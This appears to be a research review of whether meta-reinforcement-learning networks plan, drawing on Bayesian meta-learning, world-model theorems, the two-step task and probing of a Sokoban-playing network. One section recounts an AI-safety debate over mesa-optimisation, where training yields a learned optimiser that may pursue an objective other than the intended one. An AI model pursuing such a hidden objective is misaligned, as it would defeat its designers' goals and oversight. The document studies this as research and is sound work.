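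Researchers call this amortisation. Extensive computation during training, spread over many cases, produces a function that gives the answers with little computation. The coin predictor is also amortised, since it only updates its counts and converts them into a probability, without comparing hypotheses about the bias.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a slow learning system with enough data and computation can learn "an entire reasoning procedure", as well as a model of its environment. This seems fair if "procedure" means a rule for updating memory and choosing an output. Their mathematics determines what the ideal network outputs after each history and what information its memory has to retain. It doesn't determine how the network computes the output from that memory, so the same Bayes-optimal behavior could come from searching over possible futures or from looking up stored answers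 in a table.

### Comparing networks with exact solutions

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on tasks where they could calculate the optimal solution: ten prediction tasks, including coins and dice, and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten LSTM networks on each task and compared them with the exact Bayesian solution.

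The two systems behaved almost identically. On prediction tasks, the researchers gave both systems the same observations and measured how far apart their predictions were. On bandit tasks, where several policies can be equally good, they compared the rewards. The networks started out differently but converged on the same optimal behavior during training.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states using simulation, an idea from computer science. One machine simulates another if the other machine's states can be translated into its own so that the translated states follow one another correctly and produce the same outputs. They trained a small network to translate the LSTM's states into the Bayesian solution's, then did the same in the opposite direction.

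When the LSTM's states were translated into Bayesian ones, the results were close to the correct states and gave nearly the same outputs. Translating in the other direction was less reliable, and the outputs were sometimes noticeably wrong. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTM stores more information than it needs. Training doesn't penalise this. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayesian solution has one state for both. The LSTM may have two, and a translation can't turn one state into two different ones.

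The match between states is less impressive given one of their controls, in which the states of untrained networks also translated fairly well on the bandit tasks. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after each history, so a good enough translator can recover the counts from that state even if the network doesn't use them. As with probes, finding the information doesn't show that the network uses it. The agreement in outputs after training is therefore an important part of the evidence.

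These results are good evidence that meta-training produces internal tracking of beliefs, but they provide little evidence about planning. None of the 14 tasks required working out a route, and Mikulik and colleagues didn't alter the memory states to see how behavior changed. They also chose tasks simple enough to solve exactly. They acknowledge that in harder tasks, the optimal policy may be beyond what the network can represent, or training may settle on a worse one.

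### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Tracking a coin's bias is much simpler than knowing where a corridor leads. It is hard to say whether training produces a world model, partly because people use the term for very different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model strictly, as an approximation of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain such a model, however the agent was built or trained.

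The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can see the state fully, that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and it always chooses the same action for the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the junction, then step right", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

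The idea of the proof is to work out what the agent knows from its choices between bets. Suppose the floor at the junction is slippery, so that a step right succeeds with an unknown probability $p$. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- take action A first, then try the step 20 times and succeed at most $k$ times;
- take action B first, then try the step 20 times and succeed more than $k$ times.

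The agent can't affect how often it slips, so it can only pick the more likely outcome, and its first action reveals which one it picked. If $p = 0.35$ and $k = 6$, there is about a 42% chance of at most six successes and a 58% chance of more, so a perfect agent takes action B. At $k = 7$, the chance of at most seven successes is 60%, so the agent switches to action A. The experimenter repeats the question for each value of $k$, sees the switch at 7, and estimates $p$ as $7/20 = 0.35$. The same method works for every other transition in the environment.

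For an imperfect agent the switch may come a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each try adds two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so 20 tries make a goal of depth 41. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a true probability of 0.35, the formula limits the error in the estimate to about 0.11. At depth 401, the limit falls to about 0.04. These bounds are quite loose for an agent that can manage such long sequences. They are also weak for rare events, where an error that is small in absolute terms can be several times the probability itself.

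The result does not hold for agents whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals puts no useful limits on what the transition probabilities could be. In their account, goals with several steps make a world model necessary.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents became competent at longer goals.

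#### How much the theorem establishes

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, but they accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method recovers the model from the agent's choices across many goals, without looking at its activations. The same method would work on an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history, because the probabilities could be reconstructed from its entries. The table would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, but an agent that looked up its actions there wouldn't predict anything when choosing them.

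*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the full state. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for a deterministic agent. But the proof shows that these goals demand little. They have no time limit, so after its first action an agent can wander at random and will eventually reach the right square often enough. It only needs to get the calculation behind that first action right. Cifuentes notes that rewarding speed as well as success might make his result false.

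This matters for planning because an agent that wanders at random doesn't look for efficient routes. An agent could be optimal on all the goals used in his proof and still be very bad at getting to the food quickly. The theorem's full assumption is more demanding because it also covers goals made of several sub-goals, each to be met on the very next step, and a randomly wandering agent would do badly at many of those. But the proof doesn't rely on such goals, so recovering a model from an agent doesn't by itself show that the agent can find efficient routes.

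The theorem also doesn't fit most meta-RL experiments. It concerns an agent with many goals in one environment, while their networks usually have one goal, to collect reward, in many environments. In an earlier result that fits better, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Neither result implies that the agent searches over its model when it acts.

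### Was anyone entitled to be surprised?

Botvinick's claim that a second learning algorithm emerges whenever three simple conditions hold led to a dispute in 2020 among people concerned with AI safety. Adam Scholl, who said he worked in neither machine learning nor safety research, presented this emergence as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimisation, in which training for one objective produces a system that itself optimises, possibly for a different objective. He was alarmed that this had apparently happened without anyone designing it, and took it as tentative evidence that it would happen often.

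Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, replied that the result followed from basic theory. In a partially observed problem, the agent can't see everything that matters, so a good policy has to depend on what it has observed. A bandit player that doesn't know which arm is best will try the arms and then favor the better one. Shah compared this to a program playing Pong, which has to look at the ball before it moves the paddle. He didn't mind calling the network's behavior a learned learning algorithm, but he objected that readers were changing their minds about the risk because of a result they should have expected.

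Scholl asked why, in that case, experienced researchers had found it surprising. He also found it hard to imagine how a network could navigate new mazes quickly and reliably without doing something that deserved to be called search.

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term mesa-optimisation, agreed with Shah that the result wasn't new. He added that it wasn't evidence about the network's internal structure, and so wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimisation. Another participant objected that these networks do more than follow a simple rule such as repeating whatever won last time, and pointed to the Bayesian account, in which their memory tracks the statistics needed for optimal play.

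Shah seems to have been right about the behavior. The equation for $V(s,b)$ shows, before any network is trained, that the best policy depends on history, so a successfully trained network should improve with its weights frozen. It is less obvious that training will succeed, and on the Harlow task it often fell short. Hubinger was also right about the evidence then under discussion. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison, published later that year, did look at internal structure, but it found belief tracking, which doesn't require search.

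#### Search and control

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, distinguished two kinds of optimisation that such a network might contain: search and control. A system that searches generates several options, evaluates them and picks the best. A controller steers towards a result by responding to what happens, without comparing alternatives. A thermostat is a controller because it turns on the heating when the room is cold, without evaluating what would happen if it left the heating off.

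An amortised Bayes-optimal policy can be a controller in this sense. A network that tallies wins and losses and pulls whichever arm is ahead is reacting to its tally, much as a thermostat reacts to temperature. The outer loop compared the alternatives during training. Demski thought the bandit evidence was compatible with this kind of control, but he wasn't entirely reassured, because a learned controller that amounts to a full reinforcement learning algorithm could still adapt to new situations in unexpected ways.

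Scholl's intuition about mazes is more convincing when there are too many mazes to memorise. A four-by-four grid has 24 places for a wall between neighbouring squares, which allows about 16.8 million layouts, and each extra row or column multiplies that number by at least 128. A small network can't store a separate route for each layout. If it does well on layouts it has never seen, it must be working out at least part of the route from the layout itself. It could do this by comparing possible routes, by spreading values outward from the food as value iteration does, or by using rules of thumb that work on most of the mazes in its training distribution.

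## Does the two-step task show that meta-trained networks plan?

A network can find food in a maze in many ways, so its route is weak evidence of how it chose. Psychologists have faced a similar problem with animals, and their tests are simpler. In the classic test, a rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness and returns the rat to the levers, which no longer deliver food. A rat that knows what each lever produces will avoid the one for the flavour paired with illness, while a rat that only remembers that pressing used to bring food will treat the levers alike.

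Neuroscientists also wanted a test that would give them many choices to analyse, so in 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task. The DeepMind paper *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* later used it to test meta-trained networks.

### Common and rare transitions

Each trial begins with a choice between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to a second-stage state called red, and B to one called blue. These common transitions happen 70% of the time in Daw and colleagues' version. In a rare transition, A leads to blue or B to red. The participant then chooses between two options in the state they have reached, and each option's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

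Planning barely increases reward in this version of the task. In simulations from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), a model-based agent won a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning did not improve performance.

Wang and colleagues therefore used a version that makes planning more worthwhile. The common transition has a probability of 0.75 and the rare one 0.25. There is no second choice: one of the two states pays a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A random draw at the start of each episode of ten trials decides which state is the better one, but the transition probabilities never change. If red is better, choosing A wins a reward with probability

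$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and choosing B wins one with probability 0.30.

The usual analysis measures the stay probability, which is how often the agent repeats its first action on the next trial. Suppose the agent has just chosen A:

| What happened after A | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition to red, reward | Tends to stay with A | Tends to stay with A |
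| Common transition to red, no reward | Tends to switch to B | Tends to switch to B |
| Rare transition to blue, reward | Tends to stay with A | Tends to switch to B |
| Rare transition to blue, no reward | Tends to switch to B | Tends to stay with A |

The two agents differ only after rare transitions. A simple model-free agent strengthens whatever action came before the reward, so it chooses A again. A model-based agent learns from the same trial that blue is worth reaching, and since B is the better way to reach blue, it switches to B. A reward therefore has opposite effects on the model-based agent's choices after common and rare transitions. Neuroscientists read this statistical interaction between reward and transition as a sign of model-based control.

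Wang and colleagues trained a 48-unit LSTM on the task with the model-free algorithm they had used for bandits. With its weights frozen, the network produced what they called a "perfectly model-based profile". As with the bandits, it performed at chance without the reward input. They considered the model-based profile surprising under the standard interpretation, but acknowledged that Akam and colleagues had already shown that other interpretations were possible.

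### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues found two problems with the standard interpretation, one of which is a statistical artefact. They simulated a simplified task with transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The better state gave a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and these reward probabilities swapped every 50 trials. One of their agents ignored the transition and only adjusted the value of the action it had just taken, but its stay probabilities still showed the interaction between reward and transition.

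This happened because the action that the agent's stored values strongly favoured was usually the right one. Right choices more often lead to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, so these outcomes tended to follow strong preferences, and an agent with a strong preference is likely to repeat its choice. When Akam and colleagues adjusted their analysis for whether the choice had been right, the interaction disappeared. The artefact probably doesn't explain the network's profile, since an agent of this kind still has a general tendency to repeat rewarded actions.

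The more serious problem is that an agent may divide the task into different situations from those the experimenter had in mind. Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" agent treats the last trial's outcome as a signal for the next choice. It learns separate values for A and B in four situations, by ordinary model-free learning, and ends up with this habit:

- after a reward in red or no reward in blue, choose A;
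- after a reward in blue or no reward in red, choose B.

These choices match the model-based agent's in the table. The agent never has to revise them, because they stay correct whichever state is currently better. But it ignores everything before the last trial, so an analysis that includes earlier trials can distinguish it from the model-based agent.

A "latent-state" agent is harder to distinguish from a model-based one. It keeps a running estimate of which state is better and chooses the action that goes with that state. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, it earned about as much as the model-based agent, and the influence of earlier trials on choices faded gradually in both.

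#### The same choice with and without look-ahead

Let $b$ be the agent's probability that red is the better state. At the start of an episode, $b = 0.5$. If the agent reaches red and gets a reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$b = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

A planner can now work out what each state is worth. Red pays with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and blue with probability 0.18. It then combines these values with the transition probabilities:

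$$Q(A) = 0.75 \times 0.82 + 0.25 \times 0.18 = 0.66$$

$$Q(B) = 0.25 \times 0.82 + 0.75 \times 0.18 = 0.34$$

It chooses A. An agent with the learned rule "if red is good, choose A" makes the same choice without predicting where A leads.

The two methods agree for every belief because the values are $Q(A) = 0.3 + 0.4b$ and $Q(B) = 0.7 - 0.4b$, so A is better whenever $b$ is above one half. The outer loop can build this rule into the weights because A's usual destination is the same in every training episode.

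The belief is also easy to track. A reward in red or a failure in blue multiplies the odds that red is better by 9, and a reward in blue or a failure in red divides them by 9. A single tally is enough, as in the linked bandits. The transition doesn't show which state is better, so the agent can ignore how it reached the state.

This rule is Bayes-optimal for Wang and colleagues' version of the task. Both states are equally informative, so the agent never has a reason to give up reward to explore. If meta-training pushes a network towards Bayes-optimal behavior, it should produce the model-based profile whether or not the network looks ahead.

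Akam and colleagues describe the latent-state representation as "a form of world model", since it lets an agent approximate the results of planning without simulating anything. They think it may be better to treat model-based and model-free as ends of a spectrum. That seems reasonable, but a latent-state agent only applies a stored rule, so it doesn't plan at decision time.

The two-step task is better evidence of planning in people than in meta-trained networks. In most human studies, participants know the transition structure from the instructions and do only about 200 trials, so they have little opportunity to build up a habit that mimics planning. Meta-trained networks get no such instructions and train on many more trials.

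### Brain-like prediction errors

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment as part of their theory of the prefrontal cortex. They copied a version used with rats, in which the common transition happens 80% of the time and the two states have a 2.5% chance of swapping their reward probabilities before each trial. They trained networks on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 more episodes. Eight networks with different starting weights all showed the model-based pattern.

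They also measured how much each of the previous five trials influenced the network's choices, and found a pattern like the rats'. This is evidence against the reward-as-cue habit, which depends only on the most recent trial, but not against latent-state inference, which also gives earlier trials a fading influence.

Their new evidence came from reward prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect:

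$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the network's estimate of future reward at step $t$. Using brain imaging, Daw and colleagues had found that signals in the human striatum, a region that receives dopamine, tracked the errors a model-based learner would make. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether signals in their network would also track these errors.

The researchers ran a planner and a model-free learner through the same trials as one of the trained networks. The planner's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's. The model-free learner's errors partly overlapped with the planner's, so the researchers removed the shared part. What remained of the model-free learner's errors accounted for practically none of the variation in the network's ($r^2 = 5.8 \times 10^{-7}$).

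This is strong evidence that the network's expectations reflected the task's structure. But it doesn't distinguish planning from latent-state inference, because the planner used for comparison also tracked a belief about which state was better. Daw and colleagues' planner learned the value of each second-stage option from experience. Wang and colleagues replaced this part because it isn't optimal when one state is always good and the other bad.

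With transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their planner's value for A is always $0.26 + 0.48b$. A network that has learned this relation from experience will have the same expectations, and therefore make the same prediction errors, as one that works through the transitions before each choice.

Another simulation in the 2018 paper suggests how such a network might represent the task. It used an experiment in which a monkey looks at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side earns juice, and the sides occasionally swap. After the monkey discovers the change on one side, its dopamine response to the other side changes too, before it has any new experience there. The trained network reproduced this effect. Its activity formed clusters according to which side was rewarded, and it had already moved to the other cluster at the start of the trial after a swap. This is latent-state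 inference almost by definition, although the experiment had no two-step structure to plan over.

Wang and colleagues concluded that model-based learning in the prefrontal cortex might arise from model-free training driven by dopamine. Their simulations support the idea that model-free training can produce behavior that neuroscientists classify as model-based. But whether the network is planning depends on what it computes between seeing the outcome of one trial and making a choice in the next.

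### Fitting the network's choices

In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the two-step task and fitted four families of explanation to the networks' choices: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state family's predicted choice probabilities agreed with the networks' behavior trial by trial. Further training moved the networks closer to the latent-state account.

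The networks' activity also fell into groups according to the last second-stage state and whether it had led to a reward. Within each group, activity on different trials lay along a curve, and its position on the curve roughly matched the network's probability of choosing each action. One would expect this pattern if the network combined the latest outcome with a running belief.

We can tell a standard model-based learner from a latent-state agent because the learner stores a separate value for each state and updates only the state it has just visited. Suppose both values start at 0.5, and each outcome moves the visited state's value halfway towards 1 after a reward or towards 0 after a failure. Two rewards in red followed by two failures there take red's value from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875, 0.44 and finally 0.22. Blue is still at 0.5, so the learner now prefers B. In Wang and colleagues' 2016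 version of the task, the two rewards and two failures cancel exactly for a latent-state agent, so its belief returns to 0.5 and it has no preference.

The 2022 work is a conference abstract and lacks the numbers needed to judge how close the fits were. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) have since supported its main finding with a different method in a full paper, *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. They fitted networks of only a few units to the choices of a person, an animal or an artificial agent, then plotted how each outcome changed the preference for one action over the other. When they applied this method to a meta-RL agent trained on the two-step task, the agent's strategy was closer to Bayesian inference with a single changing quantity than to model-based reinforcement learning.

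Both results considerably weaken the original interpretation, but they don't quite show that the networks never look ahead, because the model-based learners in such comparisons usually learn the value of each state separately. A planner that starts from a belief, like the one Wang and colleagues used for comparison in 2018, instead bases its choices on the same single number as a latent-state agent. As long as the transitions stay the same, no amount of choice data can distinguish the two. The simpler explanation is that the network stores the rule, since working it out again on every trial would bring no benefit.

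### Remembering an old trial

In most meta-RL experiments, the network loses what it has learned about a task when its memory is reset. *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) added a longer-lasting store. When a task ends, the system saves the LSTM's memory state together with a cue that identifies the task. If a similar cue appears later, the system retrieves that state, and a learned gate controls how much of it is added to the current one.

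They tested this system on a version of the two-step task that included reminders of earlier trials. Each trial had its own barcode, which appeared at the second stage. In the second half of each block of 100 trials, the system sometimes saw a barcode from an earlier trial before making its first choice. If it then reached the same second-stage state as on that earlier trial, it always got the same result. Otherwise, the state it reached gave a reward with its current probability, 0.9 or 0.1. A player who remembered getting a reward in the blue state should therefore choose B, which usually leads there, even if they had reached blue on the earlier trial through a rare transition from A.

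Ritter and colleagues fitted the system's choices with a weighted mixture of four strategies. Two learned from the previous trial, one model-free and one model-based, and the other two learned from the remembered trial in the same two ways. Without flashbacks, the system's choices reflected both ways of learning from the previous trial. With flashbacks, they also reflected model-based, but not model-free, learning from the remembered trial. Researchers had found the same combination in people. *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by Ritter, Wang and colleagues, presents this as an extension of the 2018 prefrontal theory to memories of particular events.

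The experiment shows that the system can retrieve an old outcome and use it consistently with the transition structure. This is more demanding than keeping a tally, because the relevant trial may be dozens of trials back. But a four-entry table is again enough to make the choice: A if the remembered outcome was a reward in red or a failure in blue, and B if it was a reward in blue or a failure in red. The reward-as-cue habit works the same way, using a more recent trial. The mixture that Ritter and colleagues fitted had no term for such habits, so a system that relied on one could have received a high model-based score.

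Their evidence about the gate is also rather weak. The gate was more open on average when the system chose correctly (0.365) than when it chose wrongly (0.358). The difference is statistically reliable but so small that, as Ritter and colleagues acknowledge, other processes may also control how the system uses its memories.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, showed signs of model-based learning on the two-step task. This result is mostly of historical interest, since GPT-3 is several generations old. Akam and colleagues' objection applies here too, and the model's training text may have included descriptions of the task, which was already well known.

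### Changing the transitions

The stored rule works only while A usually leads to red. If the experimenter reverses the transitions so that A usually leads to blue, and the agent is still 90% sure that red is the better state, A is now worth 0.34 and B 0.66. An agent that follows the old rule keeps choosing A, while one that has noticed the reversal and works through the new transitions chooses B.

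Akam and colleagues proposed adding such reversals to the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment in which the common transitions occasionally became the rare ones. This prevents a subject from relying on a fixed link between where it last found reward and what it should do next. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version in which a cue signals each reversal, so the subject doesn't have to discover it by trial and error.

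How to interpret a meta-trained network's performance depends heavily on whether the reversals also occur in training. If they appear only at test, success would be impressive, but failure would be hard to interpret. A network that uses the transitions to plan could still fail, because training on fixed transitions would not have rewarded it for detecting a change in them.

If reversals occur in training, the network can learn a longer list of responses. Red or blue may be the better state, and A may lead mainly to red or mainly to blue, which makes four combinations. The right action depends on both facts. Akam and colleagues point out that this makes the habit harder to learn, but four cases are still very few for a network that trains on a million trials. Animals' choices seem to become more complicated with reversals. Ji-An and colleagues needed four units to best predict the choices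 of 17 mice on the task with reversals, whereas two were enough for four rats on the ordinary version.

A more convincing test would have too many arrangements of actions and states to learn one by one. If five actions each led mainly to a different one of five states, there would be 120 arrangements. The experimenter could train the network on some of them and test it on the others. A network that had only stored a response for each familiar arrangement would do badly on the new ones.

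A network could still pass this test by remembering which action is most likely to lead to the best state, without weighing anything else. To rule that out, the experimenter could add a state of middling value. Suppose three states give a reward with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Action A leads to the best state half the time and to the worst state otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.50. Action B leads to the best state only 40% of the time but to the middling one otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.66. An agent that only goes for the best state will choose A, while one that weighs all the consequences will choose B.

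Even this would test only a very short plan. The agent makes one decision per trial and has two or three outcomes to consider, so it never has to work out a sequence in which an early move makes a later one possible.

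## Can a generic recurrent network learn to search ahead?

Unlike the two-step task, the puzzle game Sokoban requires long sequences of moves to push boxes around a warehouse, and the player can't undo a bad push.

In the version of Sokoban most researchers use, the board is a ten-by-ten grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. When the player walks into a box, it slides one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level can't be finished unless that corner is a target. Finishing a level earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, and pushing a box off a target loses 1. Each step also subtracts a small amount.

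Short-sighted play can lose points under these rules. Suppose a target lies at the entrance to a corridor, with a box beside it, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target earns a point at once, but it blocks the corridor, so the player can never earn the 10 points for finishing. The player has to push the first box aside, push the second box onto the far target, and then come back for the first. Memorising levels doesn't help either, because researchers test the agent on levels it has never seen.

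### Several rounds of computation per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a fairly ordinary network could learn to play Sokoban well from reward alone. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, chooses each move as follows:

1. An encoder made of convolutional layers turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square.
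2. Three memory layers process this grid in turn. Each is a ConvLSTM, an LSTM whose memory is itself laid out as a grid, so that each square's memory updates from its own contents and those of its neighbours.
3. The network runs the whole stack three times, with the same weights, before the agent moves. Each run is called a tick.
4. A final block reads the top layer and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of future reward.

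If $i_t$ is the encoded picture, $s_t$ the contents of all the memory layers after step $t$, and $f_\theta$ one pass through the stack, then

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Guez and colleagues call this network DRC(3,3), for three layers and three ticks. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished computation while the agent walks. The filters are three squares wide, so each layer passes information only one square further. To spread information faster, the layers also receive a pooled summary of the whole board.

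The network was trained with a model-free actor-critic method and had no examples from a planner to imitate. It has no component that predicts the next board and no routine that tries out moves.

### Scores and thinking time

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with other networks on new levels at the easiest difficulty. Three of the other networks had planning structure built in. I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model, ATreeC builds a small tree of predicted states inside the network, and the value iteration network runs fixed sweeps of value iteration.

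| System | Planning structure | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network without memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Imagined futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM with no grid in its memory | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree of predicted states | 1% | 57% |
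| Value iteration network | Fixed sweeps | 12% | 56% |

The comparison is a little unfair to I2A, whose original paper reported 90% under somewhat different training conditions. Value iteration networks also did much better on simple route-finding, the problem they were designed for. On 32-by-32 grids with obstacles, a value iteration network solved 80% of layouts after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC. By the end of training, the DRC was slightly ahead, at 99% to 97%.

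A high score is weak evidence of planning, since a plain convolutional network with no memory solved 92% of the Sokoban levels. Guez and colleagues therefore looked for behavior expected of a planner. They didn't want to tie planning to a particular mechanism, and asked whether it would make sense to say that a network isn't planning if it imitates a planner almost perfectly.

DRC(3,3) generalised well from limited data. After training on only 10,000 levels, it solved 6.5% fewer new levels than training levels, while the gap was 33.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. An agent trained on levels with four boxes lost 3.5% of its success rate on levels with seven.

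They also held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network ran more ticks on the same picture. This raised the success rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker trained agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. The LSTM with no grid didn't improve. The improvement is hard to explain if the network only looks up a response to the board, because the board hasn't changed, but we can't tell from it what the extra ticks compute.

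Levin Tree Search, a hand-written search guided by a small DRC, still solved more of the hardest levels than a larger network, DRC(9,1). The search solved 94% in ten hours, while the network solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### Reading a plan from the memory

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) agent for evidence of their three conditions for planning. They trained it for 250 million steps on the easiest grade of levels, then guessed what it would need to represent if it planned. They settled on two facts about each square:

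- whether the agent will step onto the square later, and if so, from which direction it will next arrive;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Each fact has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The probes were deliberately weak. The standard probe had 160 weights and took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The answer depends on moves the agent may not make for dozens of steps.

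These probes did far better than ones trained on the raw board. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the network evidently stores the plan for a square at that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows over the whole board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The mistakes were usually in the agent's own path between pushes, and later steps almost always corrected them.

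The plans also improved with time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the plan after each tick. They scored how well each plan predicted what the agent eventually did, using the F1 measure, which penalises both missed and false predictions. They averaged it over the five answers so that the many "never" squares didn't dominate. The score rose over the 15 ticks.

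#### Does it evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues show many examples of the network changing its planned route when the consequences look bad, using levels they designed for the purpose. In one example, the plan after the first tick is to move a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent from reaching another box. A few ticks later, the plan has changed to a longer route. In other examples, the network initially assigns two boxes to the same target and then reassigns one of them.

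They also changed the board during play. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the plan shifted to another. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of the five examples they show. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them. The network never saw boards without an agent in training, but on such boards it still drew routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost them many steps later.

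Hand-picked examples can mislead, and Bush and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as qualitative. For a more systematic test, they built 80 levels like the plugged corridor described above for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 squares to 14. The agent solved at least half of the shortest ones with no extra time, but needed three thinking steps to solve half of the longest. Probes on individual levels suggest that longer corridors took more time because the planned path grew backwards from the far box. When the path reached the entrance, the plan for the first box changed from pushing it onto the target to pushing it out of the way. An agent using a table of stored responses would not be expected to need more time for longer corridors.

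### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the plan causes the moves. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short route or a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short way. To change this, they added the probe's own direction $w_k$ for an answer $k$ to the memory at a square:

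$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction leading into it until the agent had taken that direction. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

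| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across the five sets. Presumably, some of them disrupt the short route enough to send the agent the other way. The effect on the box's route in the first layer is therefore fairly modest. In the third layer, the difference is large for both routes, and pictures of the plan after an intervention show it following the long route, so the change in behavior seems to come from a change of plan.

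Finally, to check when all this appeared, Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes decoded the plan from a saved network, the more additional levels that network solved when given five thinking steps. This correlation is consistent with the agent using the plan when it thinks for longer, but general improvement during training could also have raised both measures.

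### A second analysis, with a disagreement

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and tested it on hard standard levels instead of purpose-built ones. The two studies weren't entirely independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both and Taufeeque's group adapted the layout of Bush's probes.

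The researchers also found a plan inside the network that they could read with a probe, which predicted box pushes correctly more than 90% of the time up to 50 steps ahead. Changing the represented push at a single step altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success. Some of the failures seem reasonable, because the interventions tended to fail when the new push would obviously have trapped a box. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

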